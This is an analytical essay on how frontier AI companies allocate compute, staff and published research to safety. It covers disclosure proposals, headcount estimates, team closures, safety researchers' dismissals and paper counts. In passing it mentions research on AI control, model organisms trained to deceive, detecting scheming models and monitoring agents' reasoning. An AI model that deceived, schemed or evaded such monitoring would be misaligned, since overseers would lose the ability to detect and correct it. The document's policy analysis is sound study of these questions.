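In this example, non-capabilities research gets 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or just under 6%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's. If a project is mostly about safety but also makes models slightly better, Anthropic would count it as safety, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capability. Anthropic's share would therefore be the same or lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

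Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the breakdown every two weeks, with an estimate of the likely error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, so that readers could judge whether they were labelled correctly. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires of large developers. They would later move it to documents where false statements carry heavier penalties, such as financial reports. OpenAI's 2023 promise included none of these measures, and it came with no definition of qualifying work, no schedule and no report on delivery.

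Any estimate of the computing power spent on safety depends on where the line falls between capabilities and other research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw that line in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, though they admit that it is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves a model. They prefer to err toward calling work "capabilities", because they consider wrongly including harmless work a smaller mistake than leaving real capabilities work outside a limit. They say jobs that use little compute can be classified either way, because such jobs hardly affect the total.

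Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They argue that companies should be able to spend their remaining compute on safety, and that access for outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. But they would consider dropping the exemption for safety research if disputes over it became too hard to settle. That would make the limit on capabilities work easier to enforce, but it would also remove a company's reason to choose safety research over anything else under the limit.

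### A minimum share for safety

Publishing a figure does not oblige a company to raise it, and some writers also want a minimum. *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an option that would set two minimums, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research and everything else. The plan is meant to slow AI down, and the money for safety is almost a by-product.

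*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a milder version. Companies would promise now to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and to raise that share afterward. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 169.

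The 25% is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The trigger comes from comparing disasters. By ptd's figures, Chernobyl caused about $700 billion of damage, and the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused $3–6 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, going from 169 to 205 means about seven doublings, which would turn $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion.

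Neither step is strong, and ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate. The share of a reactor's cost that goes into safety equipment does not show how many chips a safety researcher can use well. The proposal is useful mainly because it names a number and a date-like condition, so outsiders could tell if a company broke it. Even ptd concedes that 25% is far too little for people who want a real slowdown, but defends it as something companies might accept.

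Anthropic would have to roughly quadruple its safety share to reach 25% of R&D compute. To reach 25% of all compute from the 3.6% estimated above, it would need about seven times as much. How much this would slow a company can be estimated with a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses for a different purpose. In it, progress in software is proportional to

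(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If safety rose from 6% to 25% of R&D compute and capabilities work gave up the difference, compute for capabilities would fall by a fifth, from 94% of the R&D total to 75%. With the same labour, progress would slow by about 10%, because researchers could partly make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them better. Over a year, the company would fall five or six weeks behind an otherwise equal rival that made no such change. Under the AI Futures floors, capabilities compute would fall much further, from, say, 64% of the total to 5%, and progress would slow to about a third of its former speed. Both results depend on an assumed formula, and the true slowdown could be larger because AI agents now do part of the research labour and need chips themselves.

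METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If so, limiting compute for experiments might achieve little, because increasingly capable AI researchers would continue to make progress anyway. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. On this view, compute is still a bottleneck, so restricting it would slow research.

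Any minimum also raises the question of which other use of compute to cut. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without reducing customers' service too much or delaying any new ability beyond a deadline. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new abilities arrive, but taking it from capabilities research delays them. That delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each ability, but it also keeps the world at every dangerous stage for longer. Customers also have to wait for better models, so the more they stand to gain from the finished technology, the stronger the case for taking the compute from them now instead.

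Under Gan's central assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. Gan chose the starting probabilities, so the results show how such a policy might compare with others but don't forecast the risk. The deadline in his model also limits in advance how much a slowdown could achieve. The AI Futures plan, by contrast, would protect customers' compute and cut capabilities research. Gan does find some support for fixing safety's share of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work, because committing early has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. Much real safety work does advance capability, including the human feedback used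 to train InstructGPT.

A minimum for safety compute could also fail because it gives companies a reason to relabel borderline projects as safety work, or to run large, pointless experiments to fill the quota. The random descriptions of projects that Dean and Larsen propose would make relabeling harder. They would do less to prevent wasteful experiments, which could be accurately described as safety work and still count toward the minimum.

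Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, have doubts about the whole approach. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the harm, particularly if governments write the rules badly, and they think it unclear how much danger automated AI research will bring. They want the government to learn more about what happens inside the companies and define the level of danger in advance. Companies would have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work only if AI research crossed that level. One of their tests for any policy is that it should not systematically put the more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A voluntary 25% commitment fails that test, because a company that adopted it alone would lose those five or six weeks a year to its rivals. A rule for all of them would delay each company equally and leave their order unchanged,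 although a developer outside the rule's reach would still gain.

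## Safety and ethics staff at the leading companies

Anthropic says that some of its safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. And a worrying test result will delay a launch only if someone at the company has the time to find it and the standing to argue for a delay. The leading companies do not publish how many people they employ for this work, so outsiders have tried to count them.

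### Counting from outside

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, estimates how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to supply numbers, so Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, which is at most 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mint carries the full column as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

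Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It counted security work, efforts to prevent chatbots from driving users into psychosis, and research on making AI follow human values. It also included some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, but Olson accepts that the search probably also missed relevant staff, since a public profile may not mention what someone works on.

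The table shows how much the result depends on who is counted. Only the figure of 373 comes from Glass.ai, and the other rows are invented adjustments.

| Who counts as safety staff | Full-time equivalent | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's list, without 50 fellows and bounty hunters | 323 | 2.9% |
| Glass.ai's list | 373 | 3.4% |
| The list plus 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety | 473 | 4.3% |
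| The list plus 200 full-time staff under a wider definition | 573 | 5.2% |

A different definition could easily raise the share of safety staff by half, but it is much less likely to make them a large part of the workforce. Even a 10% share would require Glass.ai to have missed 727 people, nearly twice as many as it found.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. They may be right, but only they could settle the matter. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work and that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind described an extensive team spread across the company, and xAI did not reply.

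A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts people doing technical safety research, lists 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from Glass.ai's total leaves 254 for those two companies and xAI. Both counts are rough and they come from different years, but most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Someone who investigates fraud on ChatGPT, for example, would count as safety staff under a broad definition but not as an alignment researcher.

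Headcounts are also a poor measure of what staff achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on predicting the shapes of proteins, when the company employed around 4,000. One person was the main author of the constitution that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models. Olson uses both examples to argue that companies heavily publicise work that few of their staff do. But the examples also show that a few people can have a large effect if the company uses what they produce.

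Advertised salaries suggest that people are a fairly small part of the cost of safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). If Anthropic paid 119 safety staff the midpoint of that range, their base salaries would total about $44 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the $1.4 billion that its safety compute may cost. Anthropic says it has more than 119 safety staff, and shares and bonuses could multiply the wage bill. Even so, doubling its safety staff would probably cost Anthropic much less than doubling their computing power, if it could find enough suitable people.

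### What companies told a survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked each company to name the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, describe what they do, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It also asked them to count each person only once and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research.

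Five companies returned the survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only one to give a headcount, saying its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff. It described their work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed teams and projects on subjects including interpretability, oversight and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" groups, the last of which probes its models for dangerous abilities. Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank, though it answered other questions.

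xAI did not take part. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which is a weaker claim than saying it had none. Glass.ai's 373 does include xAI, but Olson's column does not give the company's share.

A company may not disclose the size of its safety staff because it doesn't want rivals to see where it is hiring, or because it fears the number will look small next to its total workforce. Outsiders can use Z.ai's answer to check next year whether its team has grown, though the answer does not show that Z.ai takes safety more seriously than the others.

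### Evidence from job advertisements

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the jobs that AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of vacancies at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

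These figures do not separate safety from other research, and some safety jobs, such as monitoring for misuse, may not be counted as research. Vacancies also do not measure current staff, since a team with many vacancies may be new. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But if hiring follows the advertisements, sales teams will grow much faster than research teams, and safety's share of the workforce, like its share of compute, could fall even while safety teams grow.

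Sources that do separate safety roles are less reliable. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, listed 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind in August 2026. It chooses which jobs to list, so the counts are incomplete. Its earlier article, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, noted fewer safety-relevant vacancies at OpenAI over the preceding year and more at Google DeepMind.

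*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an unsigned website that collected job vacancies in May 2026, counted 58 "trust and safety" vacancies at OpenAI and 195 in sales. It puts the sales share at 29% of the total, which implies about 9% for trust and safety. Trust and safety work usually deals with abuse of a product, such as fraud, so these are mostly jobs that customers and regulators would expect a large consumer company to fill. They are weak evidence of how much OpenAI invests in research on more distant dangers.

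### OpenAI's changing teams

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several of its safety teams. The Superalignment team, for which it made the 20% compute promise, lasted less than a year. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports. In its letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI pointed instead to safety work across the company.

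Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how to govern and prepare for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, and Rosie Campbell left, each saying they could be more effective outside the company. Campbell said the team's dissolution was one of her reasons.

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks, and the team had lost two heads by 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela was excited about his new area and had been closely involved in rewriting the company's safety framework. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness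 work and that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governing all of it. The committee's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost. But in February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. The fullest account is in a weak source, Intelligibberish's unsigned blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). It reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other jobs and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist.

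Whether these closures reduced OpenAI's safety work depends partly on what happened to the people and projects. A company can reasonably argue that safety staff do more good when they sit with the engineers who build a model, because they can catch problems early. Anthropic similarly says that safety belongs to all its key teams. But spreading the work around has drawbacks for any company. A separate team has a leader who can ask for chips and object to a launch, whereas a researcher in a product group usually answers to someone whose job is to release the product. Spreading the work around also makes cuts harder to see, since a company doesn't have to announce anything if staff slowly move to other tasks.

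OpenAI's 2026 survey answer is evidence that the company kept working on the problem after it closed Superalignment. The work it lists includes automating alignment, controlling AI systems and detecting models that scheme against their users, as well as Preparedness. However, OpenAI gave no staff numbers, so the list does not show whether more or fewer people do this work than in 2023.

The changes partly fit the economic arguments. Superalignment and AGI Readiness prepared for AI more capable than anything then on sale, the kind of work customers are least likely to pay for. Preparedness, which helps OpenAI decide whether it can release a model, survived in some form. But with so few teams, the pattern could be a coincidence, and disagreements between individuals may explain some of the closures better than economics does.

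Turnover among safety leaders is easier to establish. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke led the Safety Systems group when OpenAI answered the survey in 2026, but had left by early October. By then Saachi Jain was head of safety systems, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

### A resignation over expertise

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He complained more about culture and experience than about the size of the safety teams. In passages quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague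 at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft safety or on preventing nuclear meltdowns.

Robinson thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI instead tends to release a system, find its faults and then improve the safeguards. Robinson argues that this approach makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures are getting worse as models become more capable. He also says preparing for much more capable models will take new science, which hiring alone cannot provide.

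Achiam, still at OpenAI, publicly called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". He said practices that had worked for models a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation had to improve. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was trying to keep its models' abilities within what it could control and secure. He said it paused training or held models back when necessary, and was expanding its use of outside evaluators. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also promised better real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

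Robinson had hired a public relations firm. According to Voice of Sikkim, he acknowledged this but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Hiring the firm is a reason to read the essay as advocacy, but OpenAI could easily refute his claim about missing expertise by naming the people he overlooked. If he is right, headcount is a limited measure of safety staffing, because another 200 machine learning researchers would raise the safety share to 5.2% without supplying the experience he thinks the company lacks.

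### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the same time. On 1 October it confirmed that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had left, and said an investigation had found that they violated company procedures for handling sensitive information. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

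Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, which can reveal misbehaviour before they act.

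Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and that the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the message to other staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

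OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said the company tolerates good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the researchers that preserving the ability to monitor advanced models would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

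Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published what the three allegedly shared. A company may have good reasons to punish leaks, even to a safety organisation, since details of a weakness can help an attacker. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the dismissals may discourage other employees from giving evaluators useful information they are allowed to share if the rules about what METR could see were unclear.

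Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. The terms of those contracts, especially what assessors may see and publish, would be better evidence of its intentions than either side's statements.

### Whether departures put pressure on a company

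Skilled staff can in theory discourage companies from neglecting safety by leaving or refusing to join. Fortune (2024) named Anthropic as the main beneficiary of researchers' concerns about OpenAI, and Leike was among those who moved there. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, also joined Anthropic in August 2024, but left for another start-up within months. Such moves can strengthen safety work at one company while weakening it at another, so they do not necessarily reduce safety work overall.

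In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues that employees and journalists have achieved a lot with little effort, partly because companies worry that their staff will come to see them as the villains and leave. This pressure should work best when the people who might leave are hard to replace in capabilities work. If only the safety staff leave, a company that cares mainly about speed may lose little, and those who remain will be less inclined to object.

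Anthropic has lost safety staff too. According to Mint, Mrinank Sharma, who headed its Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026 and wrote in his farewell note that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, amid constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The blogger Zvi believes Anthropic works harder than other companies to maintain a safety culture, but still considers its grasp of the problem badly inadequate. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's employees, but they know things that outsiders don't and may be freer to speak than colleagues who stay.

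### What happens to ethics staff

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021, after disputes with the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year, although both companies kept other staff working on responsible AI.

There is far more research on how ethics staff work than on how many there are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who develop or oversee AI in industry. Most used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and others used surveys or workshops. About 80% included people in the United States, while only nine studies included anyone in Asia. The review covers industry in general, so its findings may not hold for Anthropic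 or OpenAI.

Deng and colleagues find that awareness of responsible AI has grown, and that more companies treat it as routine professional work. Staff increasingly have written guidelines, standard documentation, company policies and software for testing models. Some also consult the people who use a product or label its training data. The review suggests that the prospect of regulation can also help, because companies build up their ethics staff in anticipation of it.

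However, many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations, and general tools often don't fit their product. Suppose an employee finds that a model for sorting job applications ranks women lower. A fairness toolkit can measure the gap, but it may not explain how to correct the ranking for that kind of job, and it doesn't give the employee authority to postpone the launch. Companies also often struggle to consult outsiders in a meaningful way. Deng and colleagues want researchers to test ethics measures in everyday work, and regulators to look for real accountability rather than completed paperwork.

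Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft has an interest in how outsiders judge corporate ethics work, though the review does little to promote that work. A larger limitation is that the studies it covers mostly record what practitioners say about their work. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence of what ethics staff do and what frustrates them than of how often they change a product.

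## Safety research the companies publish

Outsiders can count a company's research papers without its cooperation, but not its staff or chips. Several groups have tried to count the papers since 2024. Their counts show fairly well which subjects the companies publish on but are a poor guide to how much safety work each company does.

### Which safety problems attract papers

Delaney and colleagues made an early count of safety papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They counted a paper from the server if its first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and put each in the category that fitted it best. The last column summarizes their judgments of what a company would gain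 or lose from each kind of research.

| Category | Papers | What the research involves | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Training models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to assess the answers | Makes products more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Turning the numbers inside a model into concepts people understand | Impresses possible recruits and may lead to better models |
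| Robustness | 10 | Keeping a model reliable on strange or hostile inputs | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Satisfies regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain resources or influence | May make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Getting models to report facts and reasoning accurately | Makes products more reliable |
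| Safety by design | 2 | Inventing kinds of AI that are safer from the start | Slow and speculative |
| Unlearning | 2 | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Building models that misbehave, in order to study them | May cause alarm and legal trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Preventing harm when AI systems interact | Hard to say which company is to blame |
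| Control | 0 | Containing a model that may be working against its developer | Brings little publicity |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and all four have some commercial value. That value is clearest for human feedback, as InstructGPT showed.

Model organisms are at the other extreme. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice to learn about people. An AI researcher might train a small model to deceive and then test whether the usual safety techniques remove the deception. A company that does this may frighten the public and give lawmakers a reason to regulate. If one of its products later causes harm, the research could also help show in court that the company knew of the danger.

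This matches the prediction that companies underinvest in safety work that customers won't pay for. But the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the match is not an independent test. Interpretability fits the prediction least well, because companies publish research on it even though customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered the work on model organisms. Both facts are modest evidence that the company acts from conviction, although good interpretability papers also help a company hire.

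The search that produced the two zeros missed research DeepMind had published on cooperation between AI systems, for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title that lacked the right keyword. The zeros are also old. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up research on the control of AI systems if outside researchers showed that it was promising, and OpenAI listed control among its projects when it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026.

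Delaney and colleagues left out most ethics work. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined 519 firms that published AI research between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5% (about 179) had published anything on responsible AI. Companies also covered a narrower range of topics than universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions to the general lack of engagement.

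A firm needed only one paper to be counted in the 34.5%, so the share with a serious research programme may be even smaller. But the sample includes many firms besides the leading AI companies, and a firm that uses AI to find cracks in steel may have little to publish about ethics. The data also end in the year ChatGPT was released, so they provide almost no evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI behave now.

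### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts both safety and ethics work and compares companies with universities. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. Each paper had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split the credit for the many papers with authors from several institutions, so a paper with ten authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds 0.2 to OpenAI's total.

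On this basis the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI, of which 255, or about a sixth, dealt with safety and reliability. (An appendix gives the total as 1,272, apparently because it leaves out the 255.) The share was somewhat smaller at the universities, where 438 of 3,578 papers, or about an eighth, were on safety.

Company papers also have more citations, with an average of 78 compared with 22 for university papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities, mainly for work on alignment and testing. Research on ethics and bias is much more prominent at the universities.

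A few papers can dominate these totals. OpenAI's papers in the database had 17,709 citations in total, but the database lacks the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000, so OpenAI's lead is larger than it appears. But citations measure influence rather than safety, and many people who cite the InstructGPT paper presumably want a more useful chatbot.

Strauss and colleagues worry most about what happens once the public starts using a model. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky subjects and settings, and found 67 matching papers from the companies, about 4% of their output, and 217 from the universities, about 6%. Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper, so a ratio above 2.3 in the table means the companies wrote relatively little on that subject.

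| Subject or setting | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
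| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about twice as much on accuracy as universities did. Compared with universities, they wrote least on misinformation. Externalities would lead one to expect this difference, because a customer soon notices when a coding assistant makes mistakes, whereas false news stories mostly harm people who never bought the product. Medicine fits this explanation less well, because hospitals are potential customers and would presumably care about errors.

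The numbers are small and the keyword search was crude. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing cancer. It also picked up papers unrelated to risk, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety. The 4% figure therefore measures how often companies mention these subjects, and the share about their dangers must be lower.

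Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own product. They also blame a fear, held by many people at these companies, that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. People with this fear will study the model in the laboratory rather than its effects on, for example, a bank's customers. Someone who sincerely holds it would choose much the same research topics as someone protecting sales, so readers can't infer the motive from a list of papers.

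### Signs that companies publish less

Several of the institutions that Strauss and colleagues track published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind was slowing its research releases to keep a competitive edge. Taking charge of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, had also moved DeepMind away from pure research.

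Microsoft's output fell too, but so did that of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot to protect. Part of the drop may have another cause, such as papers that had not yet reached the database. The figures cover all generative AI research, so they do not show whether DeepMind held back safety papers in particular. The only evidence on that point is second-hand. Safety researchers at DeepMind told Lennart Finke, who ran a later count, that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

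### A count of titles in January 2026

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic blog posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from an index that DeepMind began in 2023. Finke gave only the titles to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, which estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then marked each title as safety or not and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share about safety changed over time.

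The share of safety research fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke had not expected the fall at Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on what it published around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

There is too little evidence to support that ranking. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one extra safety title can raise its share for a year by about 17 percentage points. Finke writes in the forum version of his post that the margins of error overlap or nearly overlap, and that the link between his measure and what he wants to know is dubious. He also points out that a blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index, and that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started posting more.

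Readers of the forum version found two more problems. Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. If a company has 20 posts on its main site, 8 of them about safety, its safety share is 40%, but including another 10 safety posts from an alignment blog would raise it to 60%. Finke agreed that he needed to add the missing posts. The second problem is that DeepMind publishes a good deal of research in the natural sciences, which makes safety look like a small part of its work even if the share is higher among the people working on language models.

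### Harms that hardly anyone studies

Two papers from later in 2026 measure safety research across the whole field and do not compare companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the shares of safety and ethics research by year and conference, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences to see which harms researchers choose to study. They found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Of roughly 18,000 papers of all kinds in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the papers they found were about addiction to AI, and none was about deskilling, the loss of skills people stop practising because a machine does the work.

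Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents that came with seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. The companies regularly mentioned toxic language, prejudice and factual errors, and gave more attention to biological weapons and hacking in the last two years. They clearly underplayed addiction and deskilling. The search was generous because it counted any mention of a problem, whether or not the company had done anything about it.

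Chalkidis and Søgaard think incentives explain part of this. Blocking hateful answers keeps a company within the law and its users comfortable, but the company has no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use its chatbot less. But these harms are also harder to study, since a researcher has to follow a person through many conversations, while a single offensive answer is easy to recognise. Universities neglect the subject too, although they do not sell chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard explain this by saying that academics tend to follow the companies' agenda, and they acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

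### Why the number of papers can mislead

A company's publications depend on what research it does and what it chooses to release. A hypothetical company might complete 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects every year, making safety 10% of its research. The table shows what an outsider would see under three publishing policies.

| Share of safety work published | Share of capabilities work published | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Apparent safety share |
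|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | A fifth | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Half | A twentieth | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| A twentieth | A fifth | 5 | 180 | 3% |

A company that moved from the first policy to the second would seem to have more than doubled its commitment to safety, when it had only become more secretive about capabilities. A reader of Finke's post argued that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models but still publish commercially useful safety work. Such a change in policy could explain OpenAI's rising share and part of the companies' lead over the universities in Strauss and colleagues' data.

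The third policy is realistic for some kinds of safety work. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies keep much of their robustness research private to avoid helping attackers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies run such filters on their products every day. A count of papers would also leave out the compute that OpenAI now uses for monitoring. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that companies publish with their models, so they miss some of the safety testing that companies disclose.

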